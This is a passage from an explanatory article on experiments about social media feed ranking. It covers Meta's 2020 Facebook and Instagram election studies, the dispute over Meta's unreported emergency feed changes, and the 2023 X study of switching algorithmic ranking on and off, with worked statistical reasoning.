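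The posts people saw also changed. In the table, the chronological shares for political, untrustworthy and uncivil content come from applying the reported percentage changes to the average shares.

| Content | Platform | Share of ranked feed | Share of chronological feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Facebook | 13.5% | 15.6% | +15.2% |
| Political | Instagram | 5.3% | 5.6% | +4.8% |
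| From untrustworthy sources | Facebook | 2.6% | 4.4% | +68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Instagram | 1.3% | 1.6% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | Facebook | 3.2% | 1.8% | −43% |
| Uncivil | Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | – |
| From like-minded sources | Facebook | 53.7% | 48.1% | −10% |
| From cross-cutting sources | Facebook | 20.7% | 18.7% | −10% |

Like-minded sources are friends, Pages and groups on the user's own political side, and cross-cutting sources are those on the other side. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of content from both, while the share from sources that lean neither way rose from about a quarter to a third. The ranking algorithm had therefore been showing people more from both political sides, which doesn't fit the simple idea that it isolates users from their opponents.

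All of these are shares of a smaller total. If the number of posts people saw fell as much as the time they spent, a Facebook user with the chronological feed saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources than a user with the ranked feed, and about 9 percent fewer political posts. (People may scroll faster through a duller feed, in which case the counts fell by less.)

Switching to a chronological feed brought more untrustworthy content but less incivility, probably because Facebook's ranked feed combined an optimizer for engagement with rules that held certain sources back. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) points out that a chronological feed drops the penalty on "hyper-active attention seekers". (This is Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, not Prithvi Iyer, who wrote the primer.) The switch removed the optimizer and the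 safeguards together, so the experiment can't show how a feed would look with only one of them gone.

### What a null result rules out

Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in affective polarization, polarization over issues, knowledge of the election or the news, or political participation, including whether people said they had voted. These are null results, meaning that the data can't distinguish the effect from zero. The effect may be zero, or it may be too small for the study to detect.

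The effects that a null result rules out depend on its confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose a study estimates that a new feed lowers polarization by 0.01 standard deviations (SD), with an interval from a drop of 0.05 to a rise of 0.03. The study has ruled out a drop of 0.12, but a drop of 0.03 remains possible. If the interval instead ran from a drop of 0.30 to a rise of 0.28, the study could not rule out a change of 0.12 in either direction.

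Before a study begins, researchers can work out how many people they need to detect an effect of a given size:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The difference between two group averages has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. By the usual rule, a result is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, random error would put the estimate below the threshold half the time. Making the true effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of a significant result to 80 percent. So d must equal 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n), and solving for n gives the formula.

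Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD takes about 1,090 people per group, and detecting one a quarter that size, 0.03 SD, takes sixteen times as many, about 17,400. If Guess and colleagues' 23,000 Facebook users were split evenly, each group had about 11,500 people, which is more than enough to detect 0.12 SD but too few to reliably detect 0.03 SD. By this formula, the smallest effect they could reliably detect with groups that size was about 0.037 SD.

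Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces the sample a study needs, because those answers predict most of their later ones. If the first surveys explain a fraction R² of the variance in the last, the required sample is (1 − R²) times the formula's. Nyhan and colleagues had 23,377 participants and put their smallest detectable effect on affective polarization at 0.019 SD, about half what the plain formula gives. This is consistent with an R² of a little under three-quarters. Weighting increases the required sample, because counting some people's answers more than others' adds noise.

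Nyhan and colleagues also report that their null result rules out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of eight attitudes. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, so the true effects are probably much smaller than that limit. The limit applies to their experiment, not to the chronological feed.

If people rated both parties from 0 to 100 and the gap between their ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure), an effect of 0.12 SD would narrow the gap by 3.6 points, and an effect of 0.03 SD would narrow it by 0.9 points. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment with several alternative rankings, found that they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD on average. That average drop is too small to notice in any one person, but it could matter to someone who sets the feed for 200 million people.

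Effects can also cancel out, and an experiment that changes everything at once measures only their total. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, saw less uncivil content and spent less time on Facebook. If the untrustworthy content made people slightly more hostile and the other two changes made them slightly less so, the total could be close to zero even though each change had an effect.

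### The emergency changes

In September 2024 *Science* published an objection to the chronological-feed study by Guess and colleagues, which had appeared in the same journal. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the study did not report 63 emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's ranked feed around the 2020 election. These changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures, were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. UCD, where the objection's senior author works, reports in *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024) that the measures began around the start of November 2020 and that Facebook's feed returned to its old behavior in March 2021.

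Since the ranked feed was the control condition, Guess and colleagues' baseline changed about halfway through the experiment. The ranked feed showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but that may be because the algorithm was showing less of it than usual during the study. The result therefore may not mean that Facebook's usual algorithm holds misinformation down.

In a separate Meta dataset of links shared on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24 percent after the election. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. The table shows the same gap as a 69 percent increase from the ranked feed to the chronological feed.

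A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for part of the gap, but not all of it. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1. If the changes had cut the ranked figure by 24 percent throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76), which is still 22 percent less than the chronological feed's.

That calculation overcorrects, because 40 of the study's 91 days came before the election. If the 24 percent cut applied only from 3 November, and people saw similar amounts each day, the ranked feed would have been at about 68 without the cut, 32 percent lower than the chronological feed. The emergency changes might therefore explain between a fifth and nearly half of the gap. To explain all of it, they would have had to remove 73 percent of the untrustworthy content from election day onward, three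 times the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. Facebook's ordinary ranked feed of 2020 probably also showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the study found.

The two percentages don't measure the same thing, which is why this is only a sensitivity check.

- Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news sites and took the untrustworthy share of those views. Guess and colleagues took a share of everything in the feed, most of which is not news.
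- For Bagchi and colleagues, a site was untrustworthy if the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check called its factual reporting mixed, low or very low. Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with at least two reports against it.
- The link data cover Facebook users in general, and only links that people had shared at least 100 times, while the experiment followed volunteers who used the site heavily.
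- The 24 percent is a difference between two periods, so it includes anything else that changed after the election. The 40.9 percent is a difference between randomized groups over the same days.

The last point could make the correction larger or smaller. A surge of false stories about voter fraud would have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect, so the true cut may have been larger than 24 percent. But the changes may have reduced such stories in the chronological feed too, because friends with ranked feeds had fewer of them to reshare. If the changes reduced them equally in both feeds, the gap needs no correction.

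A better test than this arithmetic would be to compare the two groups in the weeks before 3 November, when the ranked feed was presumably closer to normal. The project's researchers have the records to do this, since Nyhan and colleagues plot their participants' exposure day by day.

Meta and its research partners responded mainly to the suspicion that Meta had interfered with the study. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a Wall Street Journal report, they said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, and Meta added that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. But a control condition that changes midway is a problem even if everyone acted in good faith. If Meta did tell the researchers about the changes at the time, it is harder to see why the paper left them out.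 Guess and colleagues had at least warned in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge.

*Science*'s editors decided that no correction was necessary. Thorp and Vinson (2024) instead drew attention to the dispute in an editorial, *Context matters in social media*. Thorp, the editor in chief, told the Journal that another election was coming and that he cared about how people cited the paper.

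The dispute also affects how to interpret the null result. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed less polarizing than usual, they may have erased a benefit that the chronological feed would otherwise have shown. All the attitude surveys after the election took place while the changes were in force, so only the October survey could measure the groups' attitudes while the ordinary ranking was in use.

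### The sister experiments

Another experiment in the same project directly tested whether cleaner feeds change attitudes within a few weeks. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to such sources by about 70 percent on both platforms. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 users took part over three months. The researchers found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization. If a 70 percent cut has no measurable effect, the unplanned 24 percent cut in the control group is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the chronological feed, at least through exposure to untrustworthy sources.

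The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because most people saw little content from untrustworthy sources to begin with. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that such sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw. Removing 70 percent of that changes fewer than one post in a hundred, which is too little to expect any effect on a person's politics. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' more informative result is that they found no effect even among the people who had seen the most. Their measure also depends largely on whether Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged a source, so a source that no fact-checker had examined would probably count as trustworthy.

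Nyhan and colleagues changed a much larger part of the feed. They moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups down the ranking, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. On a typical day, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the treated group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Cross-cutting sources rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent of the feed, and sources that lean neither way rose from 25.6 to 35.9 percent.

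None of the eight attitudes changed measurably. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or people who had seen unusually many like-minded posts, and none of 272 estimates was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Treated users did react more readily to the like-minded posts they still saw, which offset a little of the reduction. For ethical reasons, the team didn't test showing people more like-minded content, which might increase polarization more than a reduction lowers it.

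The experiment on reshares did find an effect on what people knew. Guess also led this study, which removed every reshared post from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users. Political news in their feeds fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31 percent, while time on the site dropped about 5 percent, from 73 percent above the average user's to 64 percent above. Polarization didn't change, but participants knew less about the news. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Guess explains that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all of it leaves people less informed.

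Iyer's primer adds that the loss of news knowledge appeared in the unweighted sample, so it may not hold for Facebook users as a whole. The loss still shows that three months was long enough for a feed change to have an effect these surveys could detect, which makes it less likely that they were too insensitive to detect any effect.

The largest change was removing the platform altogether. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), the team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. It paid a randomly chosen 27 percent of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and the rest to do so for one week. Deactivation reduced political participation on both platforms, but it did not narrow political divides.

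This is the most useful comparison for judging the null result from the chronological-feed experiment. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks loses the ranking along with everything else, so if leaving doesn't measurably change how Americans feel about the other party, changing the order of posts probably won't either over a similar period. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, Gentzkow acknowledges that the platforms may have contributed to polarization in the past or may do so in other ways over time.

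Another experiment, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the election. It also found no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

### Effects that these experiments could miss

All of these experiments lasted three months or less and took place around a bitterly fought presidential election. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism who observed the whole project, thinks researchers are least likely to see polarization fall during an election. He says the team would ideally have begun almost two years earlier and started the treatment at different times for different people, to separate the effect of the feed from that of the campaign. The academics had only a few months in 2020 to design the studies, register their plans and get ethical approval.

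Iyer and Schroeder doubt that surveys of settled attitudes can detect the effects of short changes to a product. They cite an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big changes to the algorithm had no effect on people's sense of well-being or on how meaningful they found their time there. The study recommended asking about specific experiences instead, such as whether a person had recently seen something that upset them. The 2023 Twitter audit that asked about single tweets did find effects on readers' emotions, so the choice of question matters. But the legislators who want to ban ranked feeds worry about lasting hostility between citizens, and a reader's annoyance at one post is only indirect evidence of that.

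Participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiment, and the later X experiment suggests that the effects of a ranked feed may persist after someone switches it off. Ranking also affected the chronological feeds indirectly, because they included posts reshared by friends who had ranked feeds.

Ranking affects what people post, but experiments on individual readers barely capture this effect, however large the sample. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that it gradually changes the information available to everyone. The two groups could therefore have similar results even if ranking has made politics nastier for both.

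Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the experiment tested a version of Instagram that had disappeared two years before the results came out. Under pressure from TikTok, Instagram moved to a feed with many more recommendations in the summer of 2021. The Instagram findings are therefore weak evidence about today's feed.

The study could also have tested a different chronological feed. Iyer and Schroeder note that Facebook's newest-first feed included posts from every Page a person followed and every group they had joined. A feed of only friends' original posts might have had less untrustworthy content than either feed in the study, and people might have liked it better.

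### Independence by permission

Wagner was the project's rapporteur, assigned to observe and report on how the company and the academics worked together. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he watched about 350 online meetings over three years and interviewed people on both sides. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and advised other researchers not to copy it. Guess disagrees with that advice and calls the project a successful model.

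The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over analysis and wording. Meta could not block a paper because of its findings. On the basis of these protections, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credits the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence".

Wagner, whose account is less flattering, points out that Meta paid for the research and employed some of the authors. It kept the raw data on individual users, so the academics checked the code and watched by screen share while Meta's staff ran it. Under the agreement, Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, but Wagner says it also declined to let the academics invent new kinds of feed. That helps explain why the project tested removing ranking, reshares or the account itself,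 but never tested a ranking with a different objective, which would have been more useful to anyone trying to build a better ranking.

Meta also influenced which results the public heard first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects of any of the planned papers, and they recommended finishing those experiments first. The academics agreed, and there were innocent reasons for this order: experiments are quick to analyze, and leading journals like them. Still, it meant that the first headlines were about null results. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms' features do not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious person had claimed they did, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's reading.

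Outsiders also have to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that they couldn't have it. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said they could have had network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

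These limits give little reason to doubt the random assignment or the published estimates. They matter more for the comparison feed, which Meta alone controlled and could change at any time. The academics had to register their plans before the study, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform that knows it is being studied could therefore improve its feed for the study. They don't show that Meta did so in 2020, when it was dealing with an election crisis. But when they wrote four years later, the company still had not disclosed exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

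## The X experiment of 2023: switching the ranking on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiment took ranking away from people who had used it for years. If ranking had already changed their opinions, or whom they followed, three months without it might not have reversed those changes. Testing this requires a second group of people who start without ranking and then get it.

In 2023, X had users on both chronological and ranked feeds because its app offered a tab for each. That summer Gauthier and colleagues, four academics at universities in Italy, Switzerland and France, paid American users to stay on one tab or the other. They worked without X's help, so the company could not veto the design or choose the comparison, but they also had no access to its records of who saw what.

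### Two experiments in one

YouGov, a polling company, contacted 13,265 members of its American panel in July 2023 and kept only those who used X at least several times a month. A first survey was completed by 6,043 people, and during it a computer randomly assigned each of them to the ranked or the chronological feed. They would earn $2.50 for keeping to that feed and answering a second survey. The second survey was answered by 4,965 of them, on average seven weeks and a day after joining. Of those who answered it, 46 percent were Democrats and 21 percent Republicans.

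The first survey also asked which feed people were already using, and 76 percent said the ranked feed, X's default. Of the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, 1,841 were randomly assigned to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay. Of the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to switch and 626 to stay.

This gives two experiments. Comparing the 580 with the 626 shows what switching ranking on does to people who had been doing without it. Comparing the 1,841 with the 1,918 shows what switching it off does to people who were used to it, which is what the Facebook experiment measured. Gauthier and colleagues estimate both effects with one equation:

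outcome = a + b₁ × (started chronological, assigned ranked) + b₂ × (started ranked, assigned chronological) + b₃ × (started ranked) + controls

Each bracket is 1 for the people it describes and 0 for everyone else. b₁ is the effect of switching the ranking on, b₂ is the effect of switching it off, and b₃ is the difference between the two groups whose feed setting didn't change. The controls are traits from the first survey, such as age, party and how often people used X. The results are nearly the same without them.

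### Opinions moved in one direction only

The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD). Positive numbers mean more use of X, more conservative or pro-Kremlin opinions, or lower well-being. The P value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the switch had no effect.

| Outcome | Switching on | P | Switching off | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | 0.014 | −0.055 | 0.081 |
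| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | 0.016 | +0.035 | 0.150 |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.992 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.123 | 0.007 | +0.007 | 0.773 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.124 | 0.004 | +0.017 | 0.453 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.824 | +0.002 | 0.883 |
| Low well-being | +0.033 | 0.344 | +0.010 | 0.632 |

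Switching the ranking on moved every measure of current political opinion to the right, but switching it off had no detectable effect on any of them. The combined index matters most because testing many outcomes separately makes a false positive more likely. An effect of 0.124 SD would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile of opinion. Costa calls effects of this size "small but meaningful" in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Gauthier's university.

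Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The P values imply standard errors of 0.02 SD or less, so the data rule out effects much larger than 0.04 SD in either experiment. The estimates are this precise because the first survey had already asked about both, so the researchers could adjust for the earlier answers.

Only the second survey covered policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine, so there is no record of whether any individual's answers on these topics changed. The evidence for a shift is the difference between the randomly assigned groups at the end, which appears in the raw averages.

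| At the second survey | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share Republican priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative about Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
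| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Follow a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

The three groups that had recently used the ranked feed are within a point of one another on Zelensky, and the group that never left the chronological feed is about seven points away. Priorities show much the same pattern. It looks as if seven weeks of ranking brought newcomers' views roughly into line with those of regular users, whose own views stayed about the same after seven weeks without it. This interpretation depends heavily on the 626 people in the first column. If that group happened to include unusually many admirers of Zelensky, the estimated effect of switching the ranking on would be too large. The margins of error account for this kind of chance difference, and the two groups being compared were similar in party and the other traits measured at the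 start.

Most of the movement seems to have been among Republicans and independents. The sample is too small for a reliable test of this, so Gauthier and colleagues treat it as a strong indication. Very few Democrats in any group called the Trump investigations unacceptable, so a small change among them would have been hard to detect with that question.

### What the ranked feed showed

Some participants also installed a browser extension, which saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. It ran on 784 people's computers at the first survey and 599 at the second, and collected about 268,500 posts. Llama 3, a language model, labeled the posts by political leaning and type of account, and people checked samples of the labels.

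| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From liberal news organizations | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| From conservative news organizations | 3.2% | 1.3% |
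| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. When the researchers compared each user's two feeds, the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked one, an increase of 20 percent, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher, an increase of 3 percent. Twitter's ranking had already amplified the mainstream right more than the left in 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company.

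The largest change was that the ranked feed showed less news. Part of that drop comes from comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows more from outlets that post all day. The ranking cut liberal outlets by 56 percent and conservative outlets by 59 percent, so the cut wasn't partisan. Judith Möller, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, finds the loss of news the more worrying result because people with the ranked feed saw less material that journalists had checked.

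Liberal posts were still nearly twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the four researchers, says in T-invariant's interview *Social Networks* that the algorithm moves the feed to the right without making it right-wing. The average also combines groups of users with very different results. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent of the political posts that Democrats saw, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for everyone else.

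Zhuravskaya says the experiment can't show whether the owner deliberately tilted the ranking or a neutral system favored whatever holds attention. She sees some indirect evidence for a neutral system. The ranking promoted activists on both sides, but users went on to follow only the conservative ones, which suggests that conservative activists appealed more to the people they reached.

### From ranking to follows

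The researchers think these new follows explain why switching the ranking off did so little. They listed the accounts that 2,387 participants, who had shared their X usernames, followed at the end. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those switched to ranking were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who stayed on the chronological feed. In particular, they followed conservative activists more, by 0.18 SD, while there was no significant difference for liberal accounts. Among people who had started with ranking, switching it off changed none of these measures. People rarely unfollow accounts just because they have switched feeds.

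Gauthier and colleagues compared only the chronological feeds, to separate the effect of whom people followed from the effect of the ranking. The extension recorded both tabs, so it captured what people with the ranked feed would have seen if they had gone back to Following. The share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds was 9.0 points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a 60 percent increase. The two groups' chronological feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment.

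Ranking itself raised conservative posts by 2.9 points, and the follows that people acquired under it raised them by 9.0. The second figure is about three times the first but much less certain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, which implies a standard error of about 3.3. The 6.1-point gap is a little under two standard errors, so the two effects could be equally strong.

The figures also describe different people. The 2.9 points come from everyone who ran the extension, most of whom started with ranking, while the 9.0 points come only from those who started without it. If people who started without ranking made up the same share of extension users as of the whole sample, there were only about 145 of them at the second survey, or about 70 in each group.

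The 9.0-point estimate is also hard to reconcile with the change in follows. If 3.7 people in every 100 newly follow a conservative account, the average chronological feed gains only 3.7 points, even if those people's feeds become entirely conservative. The rest would have to come from people who already followed conservatives and added more, from other changes to follow lists, or from a few unusual extension users. There is good evidence that ranking affects the chronological feed by changing whom people follow, but the size of the effect seems more likely to be near the bottom of the interval than near the top.

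Switching ranking off increased posts from liberal news outlets in people's feeds by 0.50 SD and posts from conservative outlets by 0.28 SD, and reduced posts from liberal activists by 0.23 SD. The share of conservative posts stayed about the same. This fits the explanation based on follows, since the accounts that might have changed people's opinions were still in their feeds.

### Testing the asymmetry

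Finding one significant effect and one insignificant effect doesn't show that the two differ. Estimates of 0.10 (P = 0.04) and 0.08 (P = 0.10), for example, would be nearly the same. Testing for a difference requires comparing the two effects directly, and the published numbers are sufficient to do this for the attitude index.

The estimate for switching on is 0.124, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A 95 percent interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.17 ÷ 3.92, or 0.043. The P value of 0.004 gives the same result, because it corresponds to an estimate 2.88 standard errors from zero, and 0.124 ÷ 2.88 is 0.043. For switching off, the P value of 0.453 corresponds to 0.75 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.017 ÷ 0.75, or 0.023. It is smaller because three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison.

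If the effects were symmetrical, switching off would undo what switching on does, and its effect would be −0.124. The actual estimate was slightly positive, so the distance from symmetry is the sum of the two numbers, not their difference:

distance = 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141

standard error = √(0.043² + 0.023²) = 0.049

The squares can be added because different people took part in the two experiments. The distance is 2.9 standard errors from zero (P of about 0.004), with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.24, so symmetry can be rejected.

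The results are less clear about a partial reversal. The same calculation rejects the hypothesis that switching the ranking off undoes half the effect of switching it on (P = 0.01), but does not quite reject the hypothesis that it undoes a quarter (P = 0.06). By contrast, the effects on engagement, +0.140 for switching on and −0.055 for switching off, are 1.3 standard errors from being equal and opposite, so people's use of X may simply go up with ranking and down without it.

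The separation into two experiments was itself a choice. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered the study before it began, and the public text describes one comparison, between everyone assigned to the ranked feed and everyone assigned to the chronological one. It doesn't mention starting feeds. That single comparison would probably have found nothing on attitudes. Weighting the two experiments by size gives an effect of ranking of

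0.243 × 0.124 − 0.757 × 0.017 = 0.017 SD

with a standard error of 0.020. The authors seem not to have expected the split to matter so much, as the asymmetry "was very surprising at first" according to University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026).

This calls for some caution, because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group with an effect. But starting feed is an obvious way to divide this sample, because it determines what the assignment changes for each person. Pooling the two groups averages two different treatments. The asymmetry would also remain statistically significant after correction for several alternative splits. A second experiment with the prediction registered in advance would be a better test than any correction.

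### Assigned to a feed and actually using it

All these figures are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people who didn't keep to their assigned feed. In the second survey, 85.4 percent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The extension recorded which tab people were on, and 89.2 percent of those who ran it were on the right one. But people willing to install research software may also be more likely to follow instructions.

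A second kind of estimate, the effect on compliers, applies to people who use whichever feed they are assigned. It divides the intention-to-treat effect by how much the assignment changed actual use:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using ranking in the ranked group − share using it in the chronological group)

If 85.4 percent complied in every group and the others used the opposite feed, the shares using a given feed in the two groups are 85.4 and 14.6 percent, a difference of 70.8 points. Dividing the attitude effect of 0.124 SD by 0.708 gives about 0.18 SD. With the extension's compliance rate, the result is 0.16 SD. The researchers describe their estimates for compliers as very similar to the intention-to-treat effects, which makes sense if people who started on the chronological feed complied more than average.

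The division overcorrects if people who broke the rules did so only part of the time, because the formula treats them as having used the wrong feed for all seven weeks. So the researchers also tried a stricter definition, which counted people as full compliers only if they said "always" and assumed the next group had a 50 percent chance of being on the assigned feed at any moment. The results barely changed. The effect on compliers is the relevant one for a user wondering what the ranked feed would do to them, while the intention-to-treat effect is closer to what a regulator would need to know if they can change the default but can't stop people from changing it back.

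Poor compliance would make both effects look smaller, so it can't have created the rightward shift. It probably doesn't explain the asymmetry either, though people told to leave For You may have drifted back because it was the app's default. The interval for switching off extends only to −0.03, about a fifth of what an effect equal and opposite to switching on would be. For poor compliance to shrink an effect that much, roughly four in five people in the switch-off group would have had to stay on ranking, but only about 15 percent of all participants reported breaking the rules.

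### Users who had chosen the chronological feed

Random assignment makes each experiment sound on its own, but the two aren't directly comparable because people chose their starting feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were on average a year and a half older, and more of them were white (82 versus 77 percent) and college-educated (63 versus 56 percent). They also used X more, and more of them used it for serious news. Perhaps such people react more strongly to a ranked feed, in which case the asymmetry would reflect differences between the two groups rather than persistence.

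Gauthier and colleagues tested this in two ways. They reweighted each starting group to match the other's measured traits, and the results held. They also used those traits to predict each person's starting feed. If the traits were responsible, people who resembled chronological users should have reacted like them whichever feed they started on, but they did not.

Neither test accounts for unmeasured traits, which remain the most serious alternative to the researchers' explanation. People who seek out the Following tab may want more control, and the researchers accept that this could affect how people react to posts they didn't ask for. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), raises the same possibility and adds that they may also have strong ideological leanings.

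Many of the chronological users had probably used a ranked feed before 2023, since Twitter had ranked its timeline since 2016. Gauthier and colleagues nevertheless write of "initial exposure". If all of ranking's effects were permanent, these users would already have had them, and the experiment would have found nothing. Either the effects fade after a long enough absence, or the 2023 algorithm did something earlier versions had not, such as showing people more activists they didn't follow.

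### A small sample, dropout and one summer

With a standard error of 0.043, the switch-on experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD, which is close to the 0.124 it found. Smaller effects would usually have gone unnoticed, and any that reached significance would have been overestimated. If the true effect were 0.06, for example, the experiment would detect it less than a third of the time, and only when chance pushed the estimate above 0.084. The best guess for the true effect is therefore somewhat below 0.124, though there is little reason to think it is zero.

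Of the people who had to switch feeds, 22.7 percent dropped out before the second survey, compared with 20.9 percent of those who didn't. Möller calls this difference significant, but its P value of 0.077 just misses the usual threshold for significance. The difference could still matter if the people who left held particular views. For example, if liberals who disliked their new ranked feed quit the study, the remaining group would look more conservative.

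Statisticians handle this with Lee bounds. They remove people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same proportion, choosing those whose removal shrinks the effect most for the lower bound and increases it most for the upper bound. The gap in dropout here is 1.8 percentage points, so about 2.3 percent of the people who stayed put would be removed. In the extreme case, where those removed are the most liberal 2.3 percent, that group's average would rise by about 0.06 SD if opinions follow a bell curve, cutting the effect roughly in half, to 0.07 SD. The researchers calculated the bounds from the actual answers and concluded that dropout doesn't explain their findings.

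Participants knew which feed they had and that the study was about X's feed, but not what the researchers expected to find. People trying a new tab may also pay more or less attention to it than people staying on a familiar one. Seven weeks is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off, but the researchers surveyed opinions only once after the switch, so the results can't show whether the effect was still growing or had peaked.

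The largest limitation of the result is that participants used X in the summer of 2023, more than six months after Musk's takeover and about a year before he endorsed Trump. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* found that the feed still tilted to the right in November 2024, when ranking cut left-leaning posts by 17 percent for right-leaning accounts. But no one has repeated the measurement of opinions, and X has since replaced much of its ranking system. Reading the newer code won't help much because, according to experts in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, an AI model now fills most of the feed and it is unclear what data the model relies on.

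The results may also differ in other countries. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks a system built for engagement could favor the left in places where left-wing posts hold more attention. The researchers expect smaller effects among occasional users, who see less of the feed.

### How far persistence explains the Facebook result

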